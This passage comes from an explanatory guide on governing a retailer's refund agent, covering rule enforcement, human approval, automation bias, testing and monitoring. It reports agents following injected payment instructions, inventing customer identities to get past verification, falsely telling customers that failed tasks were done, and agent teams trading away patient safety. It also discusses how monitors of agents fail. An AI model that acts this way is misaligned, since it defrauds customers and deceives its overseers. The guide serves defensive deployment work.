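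A rule about who can receive money is less useful to the retailer, because in refund fraud the dishonest customer is an allowed recipient. Yu and colleagues saw a similar gap when injected instructions led one agent to send $40,000, in four instalments, to someone the account holder had paid before. The rules permitted these payments. The refund software must therefore also check the amount and whether the customer returned the goods.

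Using a second model to enforce the policy is more flexible but takes more time and computing. In the airline test, a model that checked each change gave task results similar to those of fixed rules, but runs took 74% longer. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested model-based checks with two small open models. The checks caught as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites this result as evidence that stopping individual unsafe actions does not ensure safe completion.

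The completion rate was at most 2.6% even without the checks, so they were not the main cause of the low rate. The agents often invented customer details to get past identity checks. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. The retailer can prevent this by having software take the customer's identity from a verified login instead of from the model's output.

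### When the rules are wrong

Software enforces faulty rules as strictly as correct ones. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from a policy that required customers to be identified before any action. The resulting rule blocked the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. Without automatic checks for such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all. The finished rules still blocked some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allowed, and they did not cover parts of both policies.

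Reddy and colleagues found that one of their four checks was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. A company should therefore measure each check separately, ideally by replaying past cases and counting the good actions it would have blocked.

Model-written rules can also miss dangerous cases. In *AgentSpec* (2025), OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of risky code. Hand-written rules for a simulated household robot stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the guarantees of a system like Progent depend on its policies being correct and complete, and that people often get them wrong.

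Changing permissions during a task creates another risk, because an attacker may try to widen them. Progent applies new restrictions automatically but can require approval before it grants new permissions. In the test by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of updates needed approval. The 1.0% attack rate in the table comes from a setting that approved all of these updates, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed them.

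### How four companies draw the line

IMDA describes several schemes in use, relying on the companies' own accounts. None of these accounts includes an error rate, so they show how companies set limits but not how well the limits work.

The automation company Dayos sorts its IT requests into three tiers by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review is.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
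|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but their consequences aren't always. If an impostor obtains a password reset, the company can change the password again, but it can't retrieve files the impostor had already copied.

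The drug company MSD grades each agent as a whole instead of each request. Its five levels of agency depend on factors such as what an agent may do, which data it uses and how closely people supervise it. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at high levels may need a technical review and testing. Before it allows the highest levels, MSD is building software to enforce policies at run time. By default, it also confines agents in purchased software to the vendor's system. This limits the damage a vendor's agent can do but rules out tasks that span two systems.

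At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, using documents such as tax filings and company reports. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a set workflow triggers it. People check the financial findings and approve the final memo, and the agents make no decisions on credit or accepting clients. Their drafts can still influence those decisions if a reviewer does not notice a missing document.

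Terminal 3, whose payroll agent never receives salaries or bank details, sets limits for each monthly run. The head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that the credential does not allow. This is the strictest of the four schemes, but a cap on the total would not by itself catch two salaries paid to the wrong people.

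### A threshold for refunds

The retailer still has to choose the amount above which a refund needs approval. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, a review costs $4 and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones. If a wrong refund loses its full amount, reviewing a refund of A dollars saves on average:

0.01 × 0.70 × A = 0.007A

Review saves more than its $4 cost when 0.007A is above $4, or when the refund, A, is above about $571. The retailer would spend $4 to save 35 cents on a $50 refund, or $6.30 on a $900 refund.

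The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Refunds that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | $571 |
| 1% | 35% | $1,143 |
| 3% | 70% | $190 |
| 10% | 70% | $57 |

A single threshold for all customers is therefore probably a mistake. If 10% of refunds to new accounts are wrong, the retailer should review those above $57 and keep a higher limit for established customers.

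The calculation also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect the pattern of errors, but fraudsters adapt to it. Someone who discovers the limit can make 20 claims of $550 from different accounts and collect $11,000 without any review. If the retailer reviewed a random 10% of refunds below the threshold, it would have an 88% chance of checking at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A customer can also split a large claim into smaller ones, such as three refunds of $300 on one order. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tested such attacks on a system that prices the risk of each action. The attacks failed when the software authorised linked payments together and capped the total exposure, but the tests revealed loopholes where these protections were missing. The retailer should apply its threshold to the total refunded on an order, or to a customer within a month.

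The calculation also omits the delays that review causes honest customers and the risk that a reviewer may wrongly reject a valid claim. It works only when the loss is the refund itself. If an action could expose customers' addresses, the refund amount is a poor measure of the harm, so the retailer should restrict the action regardless of that amount.

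## Human approval and assigned responsibility

If the payment software holds a mistaken $900 refund for approval, the retailer still loses the money if the employee approves it without noticing the mistake. The $571 approval threshold calculated above assumes that reviewers catch 70% of wrong refunds. In experiments with agents, reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of the actions they should have stopped.

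### From approving every action to reading the logs

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement.

| Level | What the person does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | An employee accepts each lookup, refund and reply |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over | An employee approves every refund and can rewrite replies |
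| Agent operates, human approves | Approves critical steps and deals with failures | An employee approves refunds above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Audits the work afterwards | An employee reads a sample of last week's refunds |

Approving every action is rarely practical. If each of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails needs four tool calls and each approval takes 16 seconds, staff would spend about 178 hours a month on approvals. Reading a sample of the logs takes far less time, but it happens after the agent has paid the refunds.

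Most frameworks let the deployer choose among these levels. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, requires a person either to approve an agent's actions before they happen (in the loop) or to watch the agent run by itself and step in when needed (on the loop). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) more specifically recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records.

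IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as sending messages and making payments. Taken literally, this would cover almost everything the refund agent does, so the retailer still needs a threshold for requiring approval. IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop the system safely. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd,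 where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement has its own exceptions, for example in law enforcement.

### What makes a request reviewable

An employee should be able to judge a request without reading the agent's whole log. IMDA recommends a short, clear statement of the action with useful extra information, such as its risk or a confidence score. "Refund $620 to a nine-day-old account for a coffee machine that the warehouse has not received" gives the employee a reason to look closer that "Approve refund of $620?" would leave out.

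Giving the reviewer a yes-or-no choice suits a simple action. For a complex plan, IMDA suggests letting people edit the plan before the agent starts. It also suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions.

Reviewers also need to know the field the agent works in. IMDA warns that someone who uses an agent to write software may lack the expertise to judge the result. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains recruiters to recognise where its agents tend to fail, for example by misreading an unusual career path. The agent's stated reasoning is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because it may not reflect what caused the action.

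Many products fall short of this advice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of agent approval designs, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. These included 80 reports in which users had let the agent act without asking and, with some overlap, 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

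Better information helps reviewers make better decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
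|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Some of the forbidden actions looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user allowed an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it. The recipient and the tool were both permitted. The last interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, while reviewers using the log had to work this out.

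Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Real reviewers will probably do worse than these volunteers, since fewer than half of the requests they see will be violations and they will have less reason to be suspicious.

### Tencent's approval rules

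Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which asks again when a previously approved type of command looks suspicious, has different default rules for different actions.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for one session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval, which then lasts for that project or command |
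| Make a network request | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Lists of tools to allow, ask about or deny, plus a trust check when a user connects a new tool server |

Users and organisations can relax these defaults for a prototype, which reduces the number of prompts, and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. The lasting approval for shell commands seems generous, because a shell command can do much more damage than a file edit, yet approval for an edit expires with the session.

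CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. IMDA's example is a line of code that copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it under today's date. The explanation covers these steps, the password the user will need to enter and the fact that the original database will not change. The explanation is much easier to judge than the command itself, but it leaves out that the backup is a second copy of all the data, which someone now has to protect.

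If an injected instruction has manipulated the agent, its plain-language explanation of its own action may also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues therefore took the details in their interface from a separate recorder of the agent's actions. The retailer's approval screen should similarly take the amount and recipient from the payment software, not from the agent's summary.

### Approval fatigue

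People read approval requests less carefully as an agent makes more of them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides which actions may proceed without human approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

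The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and its announcement does not report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An employee whose main job is to review refunds might do much better. Still, if the retailer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, approval would save more than it costs only for refunds above about $2,940, instead of $571.

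Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were as serious as damaging a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

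Developers' accounts are consistent with these results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that attention lasts longer when a request stands out.

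*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. If the retailer's staff review the 100 riskiest refunds each month, 20 of which are wrong, and catch 70% of the errors, they stop 14 wrong refunds. If they instead review 1,000 refunds, 40 of which are wrong, and fatigue lowers their catch rate to 30%, they stop only 12.

### Rules that return the decision to the user

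Letting people set rules in advance should reduce approval prompts, but it may not improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

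| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only on actions that a model referred to them | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance to allow, ask or never allow | 39.6% |

Participants who could set rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. They still felt as much in control as the other groups.

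The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, and because some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. For example, 88% of people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But the result is still a good reason for the retailer to set firm limits for clear cases, such as a second refund for the same item.

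### Automation bias when AI only gives advice

Older evidence on automation bias mostly concerns systems that advise people rather than act. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so no language model was involved.

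Training may not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

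The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a refund on the retailer's approval screen should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

These results suggest that the EU's requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias will have limited effect by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that contribute to the bias. The provider can warn about the bias, but only the retailer can set working conditions such as how many refunds an employee reviews in an afternoon.

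### Override rate, response time and planted errors

IMDA recommends two indicators of whether oversight is working. The override rate is the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change, and a low rate may mean they approve actions without looking. The response time is how long reviewers take to decide, and a short one may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

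Neither indicator is clear by itself. A careful reviewer may reject few requests because the agent works well. Response times can also mislead, since Hossain and colleagues' best interface led to faster decisions than the full log, with no sign that they were worse. Employees who know that managers track these numbers may also reject a few good requests or wait before clicking.

Planted errors can help show whether a reviewer approves an agent's work because the work is good or because the reviewer is careless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends adding known mistakes to an agent's output and checking whether people notice them. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind.

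Suppose two employees at a retailer oversee different agents. Each reviews 1,000 real requests and rejects ten, so both have an override rate of 1%. The retailer also gives each of them 20 requests with planted errors.

| | Employee A | Employee B |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests rejected | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Estimated real errors | 10 / 0.9 = 11 | 10 / 0.2 = 50 |
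| Estimated real errors missed | 1 | 40 |

Employee A has a good agent, while employee B is probably letting many mistakes through. The estimate of 40 missed mistakes is rough, because with only 20 planted errors, B's true catch rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. It also assumes that B was right to reject all ten real requests and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted errors are too obvious, such as $5,000 refunds for kettles, even careless employees will catch them.

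The test should include some unusual but valid requests, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The payment software must block the planted requests, even if an employee approves them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could repurpose the data to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, so they keep the skills needed to judge it. At the retailer, employees could answer some emails themselves each week.

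### Who answers for the agent

A reviewer who approves a wrong refund shares responsibility with whoever chose the threshold, designed the approval screen and decided how many requests each reviewer would handle. IMDA suggests how a company could divide these responsibilities.

| Who | Responsibilities | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Set goals, permitted uses, data limits and the approach to risk | Decide whether the agent may pay refunds, and what losses are acceptable |
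| Product team | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Build the approval screen and measure wrong refunds |
| Security team | Set basic safeguards and test attacks | Send the agent emails with hidden instructions |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults | Report refunds that look wrong |
| Vendors | Meet contract terms on security, performance and data | Tell the retailer before changing the model |

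A contract can assign duties to a vendor, but the deployer remains accountable for what its agent does, as Air Canada found. IMDA therefore advises companies to ask vendors how their agents handle data and whether they log every tool call. If the answers are poor, the company should restrict the agent's access or look for another product. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government bodies to assign a person to answer for the outcomes of a multi-agent system and to keep records linking those outcomes to the agents' actions.

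PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, divides responsibility by task. Three agents draft research and analysis sections for its internal reports, and four groups share the responsibility:

- The use case owner confirms that the application serves a legitimate need, and answers for its responsible use and human oversight.
- The technology risk team advises on security, compliance and access to data.
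- The AI Factory, which built the application, maintains its safeguards and monitors changes to the underlying model.
- The users or subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

PwC has made one team, the AI Factory, responsible for finding out why drafts get worse after the model's supplier releases a new version. Companies often leave this job unassigned, and users may notice only that they have more to correct.

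The last check in this arrangement is weaker because the people who want a report quickly may also approve it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. Such a conflict of interest matters less for an internal draft than for a payment. At the retailer, an employee whose bonus depends on closing complaints quickly should not also approve large refunds.

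### Responsibility within a team of agents

Responsibility can also get lost between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two software tasks and ten consulting proposals. Each software team had a manager agent, which divided the work, and eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, and the study tested five models.

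One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

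Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use tests of one agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how the team will behave.

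Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program or to fix harm when they found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation was less convincing for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

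The researchers then tried several ways to make the sepsis teams safer.

| Change to the team | Additional sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically reliable) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 |

The safety lead could change any part of the program, whichever agent had written it. The specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, which suggests that responsibility has to belong to one agent with the power to act on it.

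The study covers only Claude models and goals that conflict by design, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients and spending more money. A Claude model identified the signs of diffused responsibility in the agents' records. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement.

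If the retailer split its refund agent into separate agents for orders, policy and payments, each could do its job correctly without any of them checking whether the customer had returned the kettle. The retailer could require proof of return in a shared specification and assign one agent to check every refund from start to finish. That agent would still be a model-based control, so the payment software should keep its limits, and a named employee should be responsible for acting on the problems the agent reports.

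## Testing, monitoring and change control

A company should test spending limits and approval steps together with the agent before launch, because these controls can be faulty too. It has to keep checking after launch because customer emails, documents and the model all change.

### What to test before launch

IMDA recommends testing what an agent does as well as what it writes. The table gives examples of IMDA's four main tests for the refund agent.

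| What to test | Example |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The right customer gets the right refund and a correct reply |
| Adherence to policy | A $900 refund goes to staff for approval |
| Tool calls | The agent looks up the order before it pays, with the right order number |
| Behaviour under errors | The order system times out, and the agent asks the customer to wait instead of guessing |

The retailer should run injection tests in the same round. If it uses several agents, it should test each one alone and then all of them together, because two agents with conflicting goals can each pass their own tests.

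The tests should check the payment system, not just the agent's final message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* analysed simulated customer-service runs and found that in 47% of failed retail runs, the agent told the customer it had completed the task. Across all settings, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Test data should resemble real work. IMDA describes a trial in which Google and three Singaporean agencies tested computer-use agents. One agent had to copy test messages into chatbots. It handled different languages and formats well but had trouble with long texts because it worked from screenshots. Short messages alone would not have revealed this problem. In another task, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need.

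### Repeated runs

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so IMDA recommends running each test several times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of single runs, and GPT-5.2 passed 46.3%. The gap was much larger for the estimated chance of passing a task 20 times in a row, which was 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.8% for GPT-5.2. Kimi-K3 passed 93.9% of tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of 20 passes in a row was 17.6%. A vendor could therefore demonstrate almost any task successfully with an agent that is too unreliable to use.

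Agents that operate a screen have the same problem. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs are stable. If the refund agent checks the policy before paying on Monday but after paying on Tuesday, an auditor will find its logs hard to assess, even if both refunds are correct.

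*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before the tests begin. It also advises against combining the measures into one score, because a high completion rate could then hide a serious breach of policy.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent handles 300 test emails without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At 10,000 emails a month, the agent could still make about 100 mistakes a month. For n tests without a mistake, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

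| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Mistakes a month it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the retailer cannot tell from the test. Testing is impractical for very rare failures. The database leak described earlier happens once in five years, or once in 600,000 emails, and the retailer would need about 1.8 million tests without a leak to show that the rate is no higher. It makes more sense to restrict the order lookup so that the leak cannot happen.

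Repeating the same emails and testing new ones provide different evidence. If the retailer runs 30 emails ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 different cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on most tasks hardly changed between runs, while a minority varied widely. Of 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. Repetition is a good way to find unstable tasks, but only new emails can reveal a type of request that the agent always gets wrong.

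The bound also assumes that the test emails are a random sample of what the agent will receive. Suppose 10% of real emails, or 1,000 a month, raise two problems at once and the test set contains none of these. The clean test then provides no information about them. If the agent fails on a fifth of them, it makes 200 mistakes a month, on top of the 90 or so that the bound allows on the rest. Drawing the test set at random from last month's emails would mostly fix this until customers start writing about something new.

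The bound is also invalid if developers fix mistakes and rerun the same 300 emails until all of them pass, because they have adjusted the agent to those emails. They need a fresh sample for the final test.

### NIST's study of monitoring

Tests before launch cannot cover everything that happens in use, so a company also has to monitor the agent after launch. NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research.

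They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. For the refund agent, the first would include the share of wrong refunds, the second failed order lookups, and the third how often customers misunderstand a reply.

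Most of the report describes unsolved problems. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to monitor and how. They often had no baseline to compare results with, and few correct answers to check live output against. Logs were scattered across systems. Some participants were unsure what to do after finding an anomaly. Participants did not agree on how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation. Because they chose to attend, their views do not show how common each problem is, but they suggest that a framework's instruction to "monitor the agent" leaves the deployer to work out most of the details.

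### Logs and alerts

IMDA advises companies to decide what they will use their logs for before choosing what to record, and to prioritize risky actions such as payments and changes to records. To investigate a wrong refund, the retailer would need the email, the policy version that the agent retrieved, every tool call and its result, any staff approval, and the versions of the model and prompt. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failed run. These logs also contain customers' names and addresses, so the retailer has to restrict who can read them.

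An alert is useful only if someone knows how to respond. IMDA suggests saving minor alerts for a scheduled review, pausing the agent for serious ones until a person has looked, and shutting it down in an emergency. The retailer could use these rules:

| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same order lookup five times | Stop that run, and review it the next day |
| Refunds rise above their usual daily number | Staff check a sample the same day |
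| The agent requests an order that is not the sender's | Hold the email until a person has read it |
| Refunds reach the daily cap | Block payments, and let staff take over |

A lower alert threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the agent normally pays 100 refunds a day, and the number varies only by chance. An alert at 130 refunds would give a false alarm about once every 14 months, but if a faulty policy document raised the average to 120, the alert would take about five days to go off. An alert at 120 would take about two days but would give a false alarm every five weeks. Real sales also vary with the season and the day of the week, so the retailer should compare each day with similar days.

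### How well monitors find failed runs

Fixed thresholds miss failures that look like normal work. Anomaly detection instead compares each run with earlier successful ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested several methods on 660 simulated airline and retail runs, only 64 of which succeeded. The table shows each method's AUROC, a measure of how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

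| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activity, compared with successful runs | 79% |
| Number of steps | 72% |
| Length of the transcript | 64% |
| Text of the run, compared with successful runs | 55% |
| The verdict of a second model (Mistral-24B) | 43% |

The best method needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model usually doesn't have. Counting steps is easy, but its score fell to 59% on the retail runs alone. The second model did worse than guessing and labelled 99% of runs as failures. None of the five more capable judges that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested on similar tasks scored above 65%, even with a full description of what the agent should have done. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents as one option, but there is little evidence that they work for this kind of failure.

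Like hallucination detectors, even the best method produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its flags are correct when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct when 1% fail. At a 1% failure rate, the retailer would get about 1,050 flags a month, of which about 63 would be real failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people review first.

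Narrower checks can avoid most of the false alarms. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a check on whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so by the 3/n rule its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.16%, or fewer than 16 emails a month for the retailer. It caught 46% of the cases where Dubey deliberately corrupted the agent's information. Among natural failures, a separate check for unfinished work caught all seven runs that had stopped early, but the other monitors caught only one of three fabricated results.

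Dubey also restarted each flagged run from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This raised the share of successful tasks from 52% to 73%. The refund agent would need a safeguard before using this method, because restarting a run after a payment could pay the customer twice.

Some problems are visible only across many runs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested ways to detect a change in the mix of cases reaching a model. Monitors based on the model's confidence or on the input text missed the change. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of decisions of each type with the number expected, detected it in 95% to 99% of the affected streams. The retailer could run this test each week on its counts of refunds, refusals and emails passed to staff. A shift in the counts would not show whether the customers or the agent had changed, so someone would have to read a sample of emails.

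### GovTech's staged rollout

A staged rollout limits the harm from problems that testing missed. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk systems. Singapore's GovTech combined all three when it introduced coding agents. It began with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
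| Users | GovTech's own staff | Developers at other agencies, then vendors and contractors |
| External tool servers | None | Approved servers only, for GovTech's staff first, with more servers added according to demand and risk |
| Systems | Not critical, with limited access to data | No change reported |

Before the first phase, GovTech tested for manipulation, hallucination and compromised tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved servers. It then checked these safeguards through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described the project.

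In the first phase, developers had to approve so many commands that GovTech let them choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without asking. GovTech also simplified the connection to tool servers, which had required complicated software on each developer's computer. Both changes made the agents easier to use but also changed the safeguards, so they needed testing too. IMDA reports no error or incident rates, so the case shows how to organise a rollout but not how much harm it prevented.

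A company can introduce a new version of an existing agent in a similar way. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose new versions must pass simulated tests before handling part of the live traffic, while the old version handles the rest. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests sending the new version about 10% of traffic and switching back to the old one automatically if results get worse.

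Giving the new version a small share of the traffic limits the damage but makes problems slower to detect. Suppose the retailer's old version makes mistakes on 1% of emails and the new one on 2%. With 10% of the traffic, the new version handles about 230 emails in its first week and makes about five mistakes, while the old one would have made two or three on the same number. That difference could easily be chance. After a month, the new version would have made about 20 mistakes and the old one would have made about 10, which is a much clearer difference, provided that staff check all 1,000 emails.

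*CARE* mainly compares customer satisfaction, but a refund agent that pays everyone who asks would score very well on that measure, so the retailer should also compare the share of wrong refunds.

### Changes that should trigger a review

IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes need a review, including new models, changed tools, new business conditions, new legal requirements and unexplained drops in performance. The retailer's list might look like this:

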